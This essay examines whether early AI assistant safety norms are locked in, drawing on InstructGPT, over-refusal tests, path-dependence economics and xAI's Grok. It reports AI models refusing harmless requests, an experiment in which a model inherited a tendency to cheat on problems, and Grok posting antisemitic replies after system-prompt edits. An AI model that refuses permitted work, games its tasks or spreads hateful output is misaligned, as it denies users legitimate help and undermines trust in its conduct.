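# What departures from mainstream AI assistant safety norms show about lock-in

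## What are the mainstream safety norms for AI assistants, and what would it mean for them to be locked in?

An AI assistant is a computer program that answers a person's messages in the character of a helpful aide. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are the best known. Each runs on a large language model, a program that has learned the patterns of written language from a very large amount of text. The mainstream assistant norms are the habits that most leading assistants have shared since about 2022. These assistants try to be helpful, honest and polite, and they refuse a broad range of requests.

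A few companies settled the mainstream safety norms for AI assistants between 2021 and 2023. Others have since dropped parts of them on purpose, including Elon Musk's company xAI with its chatbot Grok, firms that sell artificial friends and partners, and hobbyists who strip the refusals out of models that anyone can download. Chinese developers work under state rules about content. These groups' experience bears on how far the early choices bound everyone who came later, because it can help show whether people keep the norms by preference or because dropping them would be too damaging.

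### From text predictor to assistant

Developers first pretrain a language model by having it predict the next word, or piece of a word, in a vast body of text and adjusting its internal numbers (its parameters) after the predictions. The resulting model is good at continuing a text but often bad at doing what someone asks. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022), the OpenAI paper that introduced the InstructGPT models, gives an example chosen to illustrate this. When asked in French for a short story about a frog who travels in time to ancient Greece, GPT-3 replied with more story requests, such as one for a story about a child who wants to know about the games of the gods. That is a reasonable guess at what might come next on a page of writing exercises. InstructGPT, which is GPT-3 after further training, wrote the story about the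 frog.

This further training is called post-training, and in this case it had three steps. First, contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and the team trained GPT-3 to imitate them, using about 13,000 prompts. Next, contractors ranked several outputs for the same prompt, and the team used rankings on about 33,000 prompts to train a separate reward model to predict which answer a contractor would prefer. Finally, the language model answered prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusted the language model to produce answers that scored higher. The contractors preferred the result to plain GPT-3 about 85% of the time. They also preferred an InstructGPT model with less than a hundredth of GPT-3's parameters to plain GPT-3.

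This training took little computing compared with pretraining. Ouyang and colleagues report that the imitation step for their largest model took 4.9 petaflop/s-days (a unit of computing work) and the reinforcement step took 60, together under 2% of the 3,640 used to pretrain GPT-3. These figures cover one model in 2022 and leave out any customers or reputation a developer might lose by changing how a model behaves. But they suggest that the computing required would not, by itself, have kept a developer from revising its first choices.

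The values used in training came from a small group. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, mostly English speakers living in the United States or Southeast Asia, and its researchers wrote the contractors' instructions. The contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time.

A developer can also steer a finished model without retraining it, by editing its system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model reads before the user's conversation. In the July 2026 safety evaluation of Claude Opus 5 by its developer, Anthropic, the model behaved appropriately from start to finish in 69% of long test conversations about suicide and self-harm without a system prompt, and in 90% with the one Anthropic uses on its consumer site. The margins of error are wide, at nine points either way, and the two set-ups also differ in how often the model reasons before it answers.

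### How a research proposal became the house style

The slogan behind the norms dates from December 2021, when Askell, Bai and colleagues proposed in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* to call an AI system aligned if it is "helpful, honest, and harmless". The Anthropic team chose the three words because they were simple and memorable and seemed to cover most of what they wanted from an aligned AI. Helpful meant making a clear attempt at the task and asking for missing details. Honest meant accurate and calibrated, so that answers given with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. Harmless meant avoiding offensive or discriminatory output and politely refusing to help with dangerous acts such as building a bomb.

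They were frank about how rough this was. What counts as harm, they wrote, varies across people and cultures, and whoever deploys a system has to take responsibility for the definition. The first version of the character was rougher still. Two of the researchers wrote 14 fictional conversations between a person and an assistant, without much design, and placed them in front of the user's message. None of the 14 showed the assistant refusing a dangerous request, and yet the models often steered away from harmful behaviour. (Why a model should fill in the rest of the character by itself is a question about its training data.)

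The wording spread quickly, partly because the group of researchers involved was small. Ouyang and colleagues adopted it, with credit, in OpenAI's InstructGPT paper in March 2022. Amanda Askell, who had developed the three-word scheme at Anthropic, was also an author of that paper because of her earlier work at OpenAI. Two other InstructGPT researchers, Jan Leike and Jeff Wu, had commented on the draft of Anthropic's 2021 paper. A month later, Anthropic published *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), in which its researchers called the 2021 work "step zero" and the new work "step one".

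Broad refusal came slightly later than the slogan. InstructGPT mostly followed instructions, even when the result could be harmful. Ouyang and colleagues called this perhaps the greatest limitation of their models and planned to train them to refuse some instructions. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and the assistant went from a research tool to a mass product. According to OpenAI's own description, as recounted in *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023), an early version of GPT-4 still answered unsafe prompts helpfully, and OpenAI trained later versions to refuse them.

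Others followed, though not all for the same reason. Meta's Llama 2 chat model, released in July 2023, refused more than GPT-4 did. That September, the French company Mistral released a small model that refused almost nothing. Röttger and colleagues sent Mistral examples of the model's unsafe answers, and shortly afterwards Mistral added a note saying the model was intentionally unmoderated and offered a system prompt with guardrails as an alternative. Imitation probably plays a part too. In *The importance of AI character*, MacAskill and Davidson (2026) expect leading companies to resemble each other because they copy what seems to work. Shared staff, shared critics and copying can all explain why assistants became similar, even if nobody was locked in.

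### Four parts of the norms

"Helpful, honest, harmless" runs together several things that a developer could keep or drop separately. Four parts are worth telling apart.

| Part | Sample request | Usual mainstream response |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant form: the model answers as a helpful AI character | "Help me write to my landlord about the heating." | A courteous draft |
| Hard prohibitions: refusals that almost every developer claims to enforce | "Tell me how to make a nerve agent." | Refusal |
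| Discretionary refusals: refusals of lawful but sensitive requests | "Write an explicit love scene between two adults." | Refusal, or a toned-down version |
| Political stance: how the model handles contested political questions | "Who should I vote for?" | Considerations on several sides, no endorsement |

Different parts of the safety norms face very different outside pressures. MacAskill and Davidson observe that the public cares intensely about some matters, such as child sexual abuse material, and hardly at all about others, such as what an AI system says about the foundations of ethics. A developer starting from nothing in 2026 would presumably forbid sexual material about children even if nobody had written about harmlessness in 2021. We can therefore learn little from that prohibition's survival about how strongly early conventions constrain later developers.

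Discretionary refusals and political stance are better places to look for lock-in. Someone who asks how to vote may have only weak views about what makes a good answer, and MacAskill and Davidson suggest that such a person would be content with many kinds of response. When customers have no strong preference, competition will not favour one behaviour, and an early habit could last because there is no pressure to change it.

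The phrase "claims to enforce" is deliberately cautious about the hard prohibitions. In Anthropic's single-message child-safety tests, Claude Opus 5 gave a harmless response to every clearly harmful request. Over longer conversations, its behaviour was appropriate in 86% of cases without a system prompt and 99% on the consumer site. In some of the failures, the model accepted an innocent-looking framing, such as research on grooming tactics, and gave more detail than it should have. Enforcement of this universal prohibition is therefore somewhat unreliable, which matters when judging whether a rival has really dropped it.

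### Over-refusal

Over-refusal means refusing a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one. It was the best-documented fault of the early norms and gave people a legitimate reason to want alternatives.

In 2023, Röttger and colleagues built a test of how often models refuse safe questions. They wrote 250 safe questions that share vocabulary with unsafe ones, 25 in each of ten types, and 200 unsafe questions as contrasts ("kill a Python process" against "kill a person"). They classified the answers by hand. Llama 2, running with Meta's system prompt, fully refused 38% of the safe questions and partly refused another 21.6%. When asked where to buy a can of coke, it replied that the question contained a harmful and illegal request. It fully refused 24 of 25 questions about violence in a plainly safe setting such as a video game. Without the system prompt, it fully refused 14% of the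 safe questions. GPT-4 refused 6.4%, mostly questions about the private details of fictional characters. Mistral's model refused under 1%, but it also complied with even the most unsafe prompts. Adding a guardrail prompt reduced that compliance but raised its full refusals of safe questions to 9.6%.

The researchers blamed oversensitivity to particular words. They wrote the questions to provoke it, so 38% is not an estimate of how often Llama 2 refused ordinary requests. The results are also for models from 2023. In Anthropic's own tests, Claude Opus 5 refused 0.09% of sensitive but acceptable requests in seven languages without a system prompt, and 0.47% on Anthropic's consumer site. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives refusal rates of 2.3% to 4.3% for three open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) on a sample of real users' prompts, a few of which may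 have deserved refusal.

Some models still refuse benign requests in specialised fields. In *RefusalBench* (2026), a test built from biological research prompts, Claude Opus 4.7 refused 91.7% of trials on benign prompts under the standard wording, though there were only 12 such prompts, each run five times. Across the whole set, including benign and borderline prompts, DeepSeek R1 refused nothing and Mistral Large 3 almost nothing. Anthropic also said in September 2026 that the filters around Claude Fable 5.1 would continue to block some benign cybersecurity work out of caution. A developer that knows about the false alarms and decides to accept them is making a new decision, which is hard to describe as inertia.

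### The keyboard and the trap

Economists have argued for forty years about when a common practice is also one that people can't easily abandon. Path dependence means that early choices keep affecting later outcomes after the original reasons for them have gone. Lock-in is the extreme case, in which abandoning the early choice is very difficult or impossible, even for those who want to.

The standard example of lock-in is the QWERTY keyboard. David (1985), in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, asked why typists still use it when rivals such as the Dvorak layout were, in his view, better. According to AcaWiki's summary, *Clio and the economics of QWERTY*, he attributed this to the spread of touch typing and three conditions. A typist's training was only useful on a matching machine, a layout became cheaper to use as more people used it, and the investment was hard to reverse because people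 do not readily unlearn a skill. Railway gauge follows the same pattern. According to *Path Dependence*, a survey of this literature, new lines nearly always took the gauge of the lines they connected to, even when the engineers preferred another.

The economist W. Brian Arthur developed the general theory of the middle condition, which is called increasing returns. Suppose half of all typists value keyboard A at 10 and keyboard B at 5, the other half value them the other way around, and each existing user of a keyboard adds 1 to its value for the next buyer. Buyers arrive in random order. While the numbers of users stay close, each buyer chooses the keyboard they like better. Once A is more than five users ahead, even people who like B better will buy A, and its lead can only grow, so the outcome depends on the chance order of the first few buyers.

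*QWERTY, Lock-In and Path Dependence*, a set of notes, gives a condition for when users stay locked in to a technology. Let G be the present value of what a user would gain from a better technology, and C the cost of switching. Unless G exceeds C, staying with the current technology is an equilibrium, meaning that no user does better by switching alone, although all of them might be better off if they had started with the other one.

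S. J. Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis thought that economists had made far too much of lock-in. In their 1995 paper, *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, they asked whether markets really stay with a wrong choice when people can readily find out that it is wrong. They separated three situations, which the Mises Institute, a free-market institute, summarises. In the first, a decision is simply durable. In the second, people decide on poor information and later regret it. In the third, good information about a better option is available at the time, but the worse option wins because people fail to coordinate. Only the third is an error that someone could have corrected. Liebowitz and Margolis held that the first two are common and are not evidence of such an error, and that the case for a remediable error rests on "highly restrictive and implausible assumptions".

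*Path Dependence and the Quest for Historical Economics* (David 1997) rejects the scheme as at best of limited use for studying history and misleading for policy. How often true traps occur is still disputed, but the warning against inferring a trap from mere persistence still holds, and it applies easily to assistants. If companies keep the polite helper because customers like it, that is durability. Llama 2's system prompt looks like a case of regret, because Meta removed it after researchers and others complained about the refusals. A trap would require more, for instance that developers and users agree a certain refusal is foolish, but each developer keeps it for fear of being the only one to drop it.

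Of David's three conditions, the difficulty of reversing the investment seems the weakest for assistants, given how little InstructGPT's post-training cost. A social convention may be a better analogy than the keyboard. David (1994), in *Why Are Institutions the 'Carriers of History'?*, extended his account to conventions and institutions, where shared experience gives people matching expectations and lets them coordinate without anyone in charge. MacAskill and Davidson suggest something similar about AI: users might come to expect an assistant to have ethical commitments and be horrified when it helps with something shady, or they might come to see it purely as a tool, and companies would build to whichever expectation took hold. They present this as plausible but do not measure it. They also think the public has no firm expectations yet. If they are right, this kind of lock-in had not happened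 by early 2026.

### Three claims that are easy to confuse

People who say that the norms of 2021 to 2023 are "locked in" may mean that the norms are common, that they are hard to abandon, or that they could fix values for the very long run, and each of these claims needs its own evidence.

A norm is common if many of the leading assistants follow it. Even then, every developer could still be free to change it tomorrow.

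The long-run claim comes from a different literature. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill argues against the view that the effects of present actions eventually fade. The main mechanism he proposes for lasting effects depends on artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that could do the work of whole institutions. A dominant power could train such a system to enforce a constitution, keep copies of it in several places, and periodically reload the original to check that its successors had not drifted. MacAskill thinks something like this is likely enough to matter, but he is not confident that it will happen.

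He also uses "lock-in" differently from economists, borrowing a definition from Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman in which a feature is locked in once the uncertainty about how it will turn out in the long run has fallen sharply. A feature can meet this definition even if it would be easy to change. For example, a constitution is locked in if a ruler could change it but never will. The manners of a chatbot in 2023 had no such enforcement behind them. MacAskill and Davidson think work on AI character today could shape much more powerful systems later, but they expect most of its effect to come before then.

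The departures bear directly only on the claim that leaving the norms hurts developers. Grok's existence does not make polite assistants uncommon, and an erotic companion app is no evidence either way about whether machines might enforce a constitution for a million years. A departure can show what happened to one developer that wanted to drop part of the norms at a particular time and tried to. Other developers may fare differently, since a rich company may survive losses that would close a small one.

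## What would a departure have to look like to count against lock-in?

Even strong conventions are sometimes broken, so to judge how much a departure counts against lock-in, we need an idea of what could be holding the norms in place and how it would hinder someone who tried to abandon them.

### Four routes by which behaviour could persist

The most detailed case for stickiness is Forethought's *Stickiness in AI Behavioral Design* (2026), an essay by James Tillman, a research fellow there. Developers publish model specifications, which describe how their models should behave, and present them as provisional. OpenAI aims its Model Spec at "0-3 months ahead of the present", and Anthropic expects to make important changes to its constitution for Claude. Tillman worries that the behaviour these documents specify will carry over into later and much more capable models without anyone deciding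 that it should, and he describes four ways this could happen.

Direct inertia works through training data. Developers often train a new model partly on text that an older model wrote. They may give the older model problems with checkable answers, keep the attempts that succeeded, and train its successor on those. Tillman cites experiments suggesting that this can pass on more than skill, even though the developer selects the text for being correct. In one, researchers told a model to look for ways to cheat on problems, discarded every attempt in which it cheated, and trained a second model on the reasoning in the remaining attempts. The second model saw neither the instruction nor any successful cheating, but it still picked up the tendency to cheat. What people write online about "Claude" or "ChatGPT" could also shape later models, though post-training might remove most of that influence.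 Tillman thinks developers can easily override a narrow behaviour that they have noticed by training on counter-examples, but he expects general attitudes to be much harder to change quickly.

Institutional inertia arises inside companies. A developer with a specification has already got its lawyers, engineers and executives to agree on it, and would need their agreement again for a substantial rewrite. It may also have built its training process around the document's general style. Anthropic's specification relies more on describing a character and OpenAI's more on rules, and Tillman thinks either company might find it hard to switch to the other approach. Developers have learned from billions of conversations where the present behaviour goes wrong, whereas a new version could fail in ways nobody has seen. People are also attached to what they wrote. He therefore expects small, gradual changes.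 He is most concerned about a period in which AI systems improve one another within weeks, when overstretched managers might give each new model the old specification because it seemed the safe default. The departures since 2023 can't test that scenario.

Users and the software built on models are the third source of resistance. People get used to an assistant, so many will see new refusals as overreach and fewer refusals as irresponsible. Tillman also thinks that users' attachment to GPT-4o's mannerisms made it hard for OpenAI to withdraw the model. But he suspects that software matters more than habit. Many companies build products that send requests to someone else's model and rely on it to refuse blatantly harmful ones. A company that moved to a model without such refusals might have to add its own filter first. Tillman compares this to the numerical codes that web servers return, which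 are very hard to change now because so many programs depend on them. He adds that this inertia protects behaviour only in existing uses.

The last route is public expectation, which Tillman calls norm-setting inertia. Suppose people know, and know that others know, that the leading assistants do not favour any politician or company. A developer that then builds a partisan assistant, or a government that demands one, visibly breaks a standard, and the public may protest, switch to a rival or ask for regulation. Without that standard, the same demand might pass unnoticed. Tillman expects this to protect good standards more than bad ones, but close scrutiny could also protect arbitrary ones, just as sports fans check any rule change for bias against their team. He leaves open how strong this route is. Fewer developers or more politicised specifications would strengthen it, and a greater variety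 of models would weaken it.

Most of this is reasoning about mechanisms. The experiments make it plausible that training passes on tendencies, but they don't show how much of any commercial assistant's manner comes from its predecessors. Tillman also doesn't estimate what a rewrite would cost a company.

### The competition counterargument

MacAskill and Davidson set out the opposing case in March 2026, as the main objection to their own view that the character of AI systems matters a great deal. The first part of the objection is that competition for profit, users, public approval and military power will determine which characters survive. Competition may push every company into the same narrow range, perhaps towards very helpful models that flatter their users and refuse little in some settings, or it may lead companies to let each customer choose a character. The second part is that users'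 instructions will limit how much a model's character still matters. A determined user can ignore a model's objections, trick it, split a forbidden task into innocent-looking pieces, edit the system prompt or retrain the model. If both parts are right, a choice that a developer made in 2022 should have little lasting effect.

MacAskill and Davidson accept that these pressures are strong, but they have four replies.

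- Competition leaves room for choice. Claude, Gemini, ChatGPT and Grok differ in meaningful ways, and companies with very different cultures succeed. There may be only a handful of leading companies when AI becomes very powerful, or just one, and the market may not have time to weed out choices that are only slightly unprofitable.
- Some changes cost almost nothing and could do a lot of good, especially in rare situations. Customers will hardly ever see how a model acts in a constitutional crisis, so they won't put direct pressure on that behaviour.
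- Early products affect later constraints. They shape what the public expects, what regulators require, which training data companies collect and what employees are used to, and each generation of models helps to build the next. The public might condemn companies that let customers train away a model's ethical limits, or might come to tolerate it, and either attitude could be stable.
- Governments will make demands once AI can threaten them. Working out those demands in advance would be better than leaving them to a crisis.

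Only the third reply supports lock-in. If competition is loose enough for a company to keep an unusual character and stay in business, it is also easier for a company to leave the norms and survive. If changes require little sacrifice, developers who reject the norms can make them too. If governments end up dictating how models behave, the law will hold that behaviour in place, regardless of what developers got used to in 2022. MacAskill and Davidson could therefore be right that today's choices matter, even if the early conventions bind hardly anyone.

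### What each view predicts

Neither Tillman nor MacAskill and Davidson wrote about departures in particular, but their arguments imply different things about them.

| What holds behaviour in place | What we should see when someone departs |
|---|---|
| Training data | Particular refusals go easily, but the old general manner keeps coming back |
| Company routine | Newcomers depart sharply, and established developers change in small steps |
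| Habits and software | Existing users and business customers resist, while new kinds of product are free to differ |
| Public expectation | Quiet departures are cheap, and well-publicised ones provoke protest |
| Present competition alone | Departures last where customers want them and disappear where they don't, whichever behaviour came first |

A failed departure fits almost every row of this table. Suppose a developer drops a refusal and restores it a month later. Customers may have been attached to the old behaviour, or they may have disliked the new one for reasons that would apply even if ChatGPT had never existed. The ideal test would offer both versions to people who had never used an assistant, but such people are now hard to find. A rougher method is to look at who complained and why. Complaints from businesses whose software broke are evidence of stickiness, but complaints from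 users disgusted by what the chatbot said probably aren't.

We learn very little about institutional inertia when a start-up departs from a norm, because it has no old specification to renegotiate. We learn more when an established developer reverses one of its own rules. Some unusual behaviour isn't a departure, because no convention exists yet. Tillman calls these "wet cement" moments. One of his examples is how an AI agent should treat outsiders it deals with on its user's behalf, such as whether it should bargain hard or let them talk it into a generous discount.

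### Five measures

The departures range from a famous chatbot to a file a hobbyist put on a download site. Five measures make them easier to compare: depth, cost, duration, use and imitation.

Depth is how much of the norms the developer changed. If a chatbot tells offensive jokes but still answers as a helpful character and still refuses to explain nerve agents, its developer has changed some discretionary refusals and kept the assistant form and the hard prohibitions. The method also matters, because a developer can add a line to a system prompt and delete it the same day. Retraining the model is a bigger commitment and a better test of whether the old behavior comes back.

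Cost is whatever the developer lost that it would have kept by staying, such as customers, staff, investors or a place in an app store. It is the closest of the five to the definition of lock-in and also the easiest to misread. A developer that loses a great deal and carries on has shown that leaving is possible, but lock-in predicts large losses, so a departure with small losses is better evidence against it. Losses from breaking a convention are also different from losses from doing harm. If a chatbot produces illegal images and a regulator fines its developer, the fine might have been the same even if no other company had trained a model to refuse.

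The duration of a departure is better measured in model generations than in months. Inertia from training data and company routine mainly affects a developer when it builds a new model. Lasting a year in one unchanged model therefore doesn't test whether a departure can withstand that inertia, whereas persisting through three new models tests it three times.

A departure's use is the number of people who regularly rely on the changed behaviour. Downloads and total accounts can be very misleading, since a popular assistant may have a rude mode that almost nobody turns on. Whether other companies build products on the altered model also matters, because Tillman expects some of the greatest resistance there.

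Imitation means that other developers go on to make the same change, especially developers with a reputation to lose. Timing alone can't establish it. Over-refusal was a well-known fault, so two companies that loosen the same rule in the same spring may both be responding to the same complaints.

A departure can be important without scoring highly on all five. A model with millions of users and a few lasting changes to its discretionary refusals would probably be better evidence about lock-in than a model with no rules and forty users. But it would be evidence only about the refusals that changed. For example, assistants' rules on erotica could be open to change even if their political stance were locked in.

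### A worked example with invented numbers

Bayes' rule gives a way to work out how much a piece of evidence should change someone's mind. Call the norms "binding" if leaving them is very costly and "loose" if it is cheap, and start at even odds between the two. The probability that the norms are loose, after seeing some evidence, is then

P(loose | evidence) = P(evidence | loose) ÷ [P(evidence | loose) + P(evidence | binding)].

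All the numbers that follow are invented to show the method.

Suppose first that we know only that some developer has openly departed from the norms. The chance of this would be, say, 95% if the norms were loose and 70% if they were binding. The second figure is high because there are many developers, and one of them may be willing to accept large losses to be different. The probability that the norms are loose therefore rises only from 50% to 0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 0.70), or about 58%.

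If a departure that lasts and that many people use is 50% likely under loose norms and 10% likely under binding ones, then observing one raises the probability of loose norms from 50% to 0.50 ÷ (0.50 + 0.10), or about 83%.

How far each departure moves the odds depends on the ratio between the two likelihoods, which is about 1.4 for the open departure and 5 for the lasting one. About five independent open departures would move the odds as far as one lasting departure, but departures are often not independent, since hobbyists share methods and companies watch each other. Applying both updates in turn, with the second starting from 58%, would count the same event twice, because a lasting departure is itself an open departure.

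The result is sensitive to the inputs. If a lasting, popular departure had a 30% chance even under binding norms, because a very rich owner could absorb the losses for years, the same evidence would raise the probability of loose norms only to about 63%. If there had been plenty of time for a lasting departure and none had appeared, the probability of loose norms would fall, with the original numbers, to 0.50 ÷ (0.50 + 0.90), or about 36%.

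### Where the evidence misleads

People notice departures because they are rare. Reporters write about a chatbot that swears, but few write about another polite one. Suppose there are 40 developers, and each has a 3% chance of departing if the norms are binding and a 7% chance if they are loose. The chance that at least one departs is then about 70% under binding norms and 95% under loose ones, as in the earlier example, so learning only that someone departed is weak evidence for loose norms. But suppose somebody checks all 40 and finds exactly one departure. That result is about 37% likely under binding norms and 17% likely under loose ones. Counting the 39 developers who stayed therefore gives moderate evidence for binding norms, lowering the probability of loose norms from 50% to about 31%.

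Other gaps in the public record bias it in different directions. If a company considers a departure and privately decides it would be too expensive, nobody outside hears about it, so leaving the norms looks easier than it is. But people remember scandals better than quiet successes, which makes leaving look harder.

A departure made to suit a product's niche can look like a moral choice. A company that sells artificial companions will drop much of the assistant form because its customers want a friend or a partner, and it may have no objection to how ChatGPT behaves. The method of release can create the same impression. A developer that publishes its model's parameters may leave out refusals because it expects whoever deploys the model to add their own. Mistral's unmoderated 2023 model is hard to interpret for this reason, since the company also offered a guardrail prompt for it. A small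 developer may also have run out of time for safety training. Checking how a company's other products behave can help. If its general assistant follows the norms and its companion app doesn't, the type of product probably explains the difference better than conviction does.

Shared behaviour need not come from shared history. Two developers that sell to the same cautious businesses under the same laws could independently arrive at similar refusals. The causes may also be technical. MacAskill and Davidson mention that some characters might be very hard to train, and that training text may already steer models towards a few types. If so, assistants could be alike because their shared character is easy to produce, and a developer that tried and failed to train a different one would have run into a limit of the technology.

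The best way to tell possible causes apart is to compare developers that share one cause and differ in another. Chinese developers are useful for this because they work under different state rules about content. If assistants change soon after a new law, and only in the country that passed it, the law is a more likely explanation than habit.

### How violators justify themselves

International courts face a similar problem when states use force or interfere in each other's affairs despite rules against it, and the courts have to decide whether the rules still exist. The International Court of Justice dealt with this in *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986), a case about American military and paramilitary activities against Nicaragua. The judges had to identify customary law, the rules that states generally follow in the belief that they are obliged to.

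For the judges, it was enough that states mostly complied with a rule and that violations were generally treated as breaches of it, not as signs of a new one. If a state breaks a rule but defends itself by appealing to an exception within it, they held, this tends "to confirm rather than to weaken the rule", whether or not the defence succeeds. Later in the judgment, they said that a state's claim to a completely new right or exception could help to change the law if other states shared that claim in principle.

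The United States had made no such claim. Its legal defence was collective self-defence against an armed attack, an exception everyone already recognised. American officials had also given other reasons for intervening in a country, such as its ideology or level of armaments, but the judges treated these as statements of policy, not as claims about what the law allowed.

The same test applies to AI developers. A developer that apologises for a chatbot's vile output and blames a faulty update accepts that the norm applies. So does one that argues that the output was satire and that satire is a recognised exception. But a developer that says adults are entitled to lawful erotica, and that assistants are wrong to refuse it, rejects the norm. The judges' distinction between policy and law also suggests that an owner's boast on social media should count for less than a sentence in the specification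 that the company's engineers use in training.

The judgment does not establish that rejecting a rule always weakens it. Political science offers better evidence for that half of the test. In *Things we lost in the fire* (2013), Deitelhoff and Zimmermann distinguish disputes about whether a norm applies from disputes about whether it is valid. Disputes about validity often weaken a norm over time, while disputes about application leave it intact. *International Norm Disputes* (2023) reports a similar pattern in six cases, including the ban on torture, the moratorium on commercial whaling and the transatlantic slave trade. Norms tended to stay robust when challengers disputed only their application, as long as the dispute did not become permanent.

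The book also examines why challengers go further and reject a norm's core claims. In its four contemporary cases, it depended on how fair they thought the procedures of international institutions were. In the two historical cases, the challengers' relative power mattered. If the first finding carries over to AI, the complaint that a few American companies wrote everyone's rules may threaten the norms more than complaints about any particular refusal.

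Even a dispute about how to apply a norm can change it. *Unlocking the agency of the governed* (Zimmermann, Deitelhoff and Lesch, 2017) gives the example of cheap copies of patented medicines. Most critics accepted that patents should cover medicines but argued for a broader exemption in health emergencies. Countries such as Brazil began a campaign, after which states could make or import the copies in more circumstances. Similarly, developers could keep professing a norm against explicit material while exceptions for fiction, education and adult users grew to cover most requests.

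Rejecting a norm may also provoke others to defend it more strongly than they would have otherwise, as Zimmermann and colleagues point out. Duck of Minerva's *Indeterminacy, Uncertain Contexts and the Dual Nature of Norms* suggests that rejection can even help to stabilise what a norm means, because states that reject one almost always explain why. So we need to know both what the developer that rejected the norm said and whether other developers joined in, ignored it or defended the norm.

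The analogy is limited because customary law depends on a belief in obligation. A developer that keeps its assistant polite because politeness sells has no such belief and needs no excuse for stopping. Justification is also only one of the influences on norms that Lesch and Zimmermann (2025) review in *Theories of Norm Strength and Erosion*, alongside others such as coercion, stigma and precedent. A norm that everybody respects might still be easy to abandon, since companies could go on apologising for breaking a rule long after customers had stopped punishing them for it. An apology also takes little effort and may come from a lawyer or a press office. If the next model breaks the rule in the same way, that should count for more than the apology.

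## What did xAI change in Grok, and how much of the change lasted?

Grok is the best-known departure from mainstream norms and has a long public record. Elon Musk's company xAI released it in late 2023. In 2026 the company became part of Musk's rocket firm, SpaceX, and took the name SpaceXAI. Musk renamed it SpaceXSI that October, after President Trump called for the term "super intelligence", according to Chu (2026), in *Elon Musk rebrands SpaceXAI following Trump directive*. Most of the evidence about Grok dates from when the company was still called xAI.

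### The promise of November 2023

On 3 November 2023, xAI offered an early version of Grok to a limited number of users in the United States. In its launch post, *Announcing Grok* (2023), xAI promised a chatbot with some wit and "a rebellious streak", modelled on the comic science-fiction story *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*. It also said Grok would answer "spicy questions that are rejected by most other AI systems".

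xAI did not define "spicy", but the rest of the post narrows it down. The company wanted its tools to be useful to people of all political views and to empower users "subject to the law". It promised to work on safeguards against catastrophic misuse. And the Grok it described was still an assistant that would find information, process data and suggest ideas. So xAI set out to drop discretionary refusals, kept the assistant form, and accepted at least the gravest hard prohibitions. Its plans for political stance were less clear, since a chatbot could try to serve people of all political views by staying neutral or by agreeing with each of them.

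xAI described the beta as the best it could do with two months of training. A newcomer could evidently produce a chatbot with a noticeably different manner very quickly, which fits the idea that company routine is one of the things that slows established developers down.

When Fortune (2023) asked ChatGPT about its refusals, it replied that it wouldn't answer questions about political bias or propaganda, conspiracy theories or "nonsensical content". This is weak evidence about OpenAI's policy, because chatbots often describe their own rules wrongly. Tests that Röttger and colleagues ran that year are better evidence, and they found that Llama 2 refused far more safe questions than GPT-4 did. xAI's complaint about rivals' refusals was therefore much fairer as a criticism of Meta than of OpenAI.

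### The case for a less guarded chatbot

Over-refusal is the best-supported reason to want something like Grok. Refusing a harmless question protects nobody. Over-refusal also affects novelists, historians, nurses and security researchers more than most people, because they ask about violence, drugs and break-ins as part of their work.

People who defend Grok on grounds of free expression would object to refusals even if every one were accurate. An adult may lawfully write an offensive joke or argue one side of a political question, and on this view a company that sells writing tools shouldn't refuse to help with either. The objection is stronger when a handful of companies all refuse the same things, because users then have nowhere else to go, so even someone who dislikes Grok's manner could be glad that it exists.

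Musk has also said that training an AI to be "woke" amounts to training it to lie, and that this could be deadly. He seems to worry that a model taught to give comfortable falsehoods on some subjects will become more deceptive in general. This is somewhat plausible, given the experiments Tillman describes, in which models learned more from training than the researchers intended. But the same worry applies when an owner trains a model towards his own opinions.

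Another argument is that refusing is pointless when the answer is easy to find online. Musk made it in 2023, after sharing a screenshot of Grok explaining how to make cocaine. It also appears in xAI's policy on severe risks, the *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), under which its models may answer even some dangerous requests if the information is easily available. The best reply is in the same document, where xAI concedes that a model without safeguards could help someone compile scattered knowledge and get past obstacles to building a weapon much faster. If so, showing that each fact is easy to find doesn't settle whether a model should put them together.

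The free-expression argument is also stronger for private chats than for much of what Grok does. On X, the social network Musk owns, Grok replies in public, so its answers reach people who didn't ask for them and who may be their subject. Even if users have a right to ask for an offensive joke, it doesn't obviously follow that they can have a company's chatbot publish one about a stranger.

### What a few lines of instructions did

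A user on X can tag Grok's account beneath a post and get a public reply. A program combines the system prompt, the posts in the thread and the user's request into one text, which the model then continues. xAI lists obedience to an "instruction hierarchy" among the values it trains into its models, which roughly means that instructions in the system prompt take priority over the user's. An engineer who adds one sentence to that prompt therefore changes every reply at once.

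This happened at least three times in 2025. In February, users noticed that Grok was withholding answers that said Musk and Donald Trump spread misinformation. xAI's chief engineer, Igor Babuschkin, said that an employee who had come from OpenAI had changed the system prompt without authorisation, thinking it would help, and that the company did not support the change. His explanation appears in Mezha.Media's *Чат-бот Grok заблокував відповіді, які стверджували, що Маск і Трамп поширюють дезінформацію*, a Ukrainian report based on one in The Verge.

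On 14 May, Grok began to bring up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa when replying to posts about unrelated subjects such as baseball. xAI said that someone had violated its policies by altering the reply bot's prompt without authorisation in the early hours, to make it give a specific response on a political topic. The company promised to publish its system prompts on the code-sharing site GitHub, tighten its review of changes to them, and have staff monitor Grok's answers around the clock.

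The replies were probably so irrelevant because of how system prompts work. A model receives the system prompt again with every post, as part of the text it must respond to. If an instruction about South Africa doesn't specify when it applies, the model may treat it as part of the present task rather than as guidance for when the subject comes up, particularly when the post contains little to respond to.

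The July episode was much worse. Early that month xAI added a line to its published prompt telling Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. On 8 July Grok's account praised Hitler, called itself "MechaHitler", and made insinuations about people with Jewish surnames. xAI deleted posts, removed the line, and on 12 July apologised for what it called Grok's horrific behaviour.

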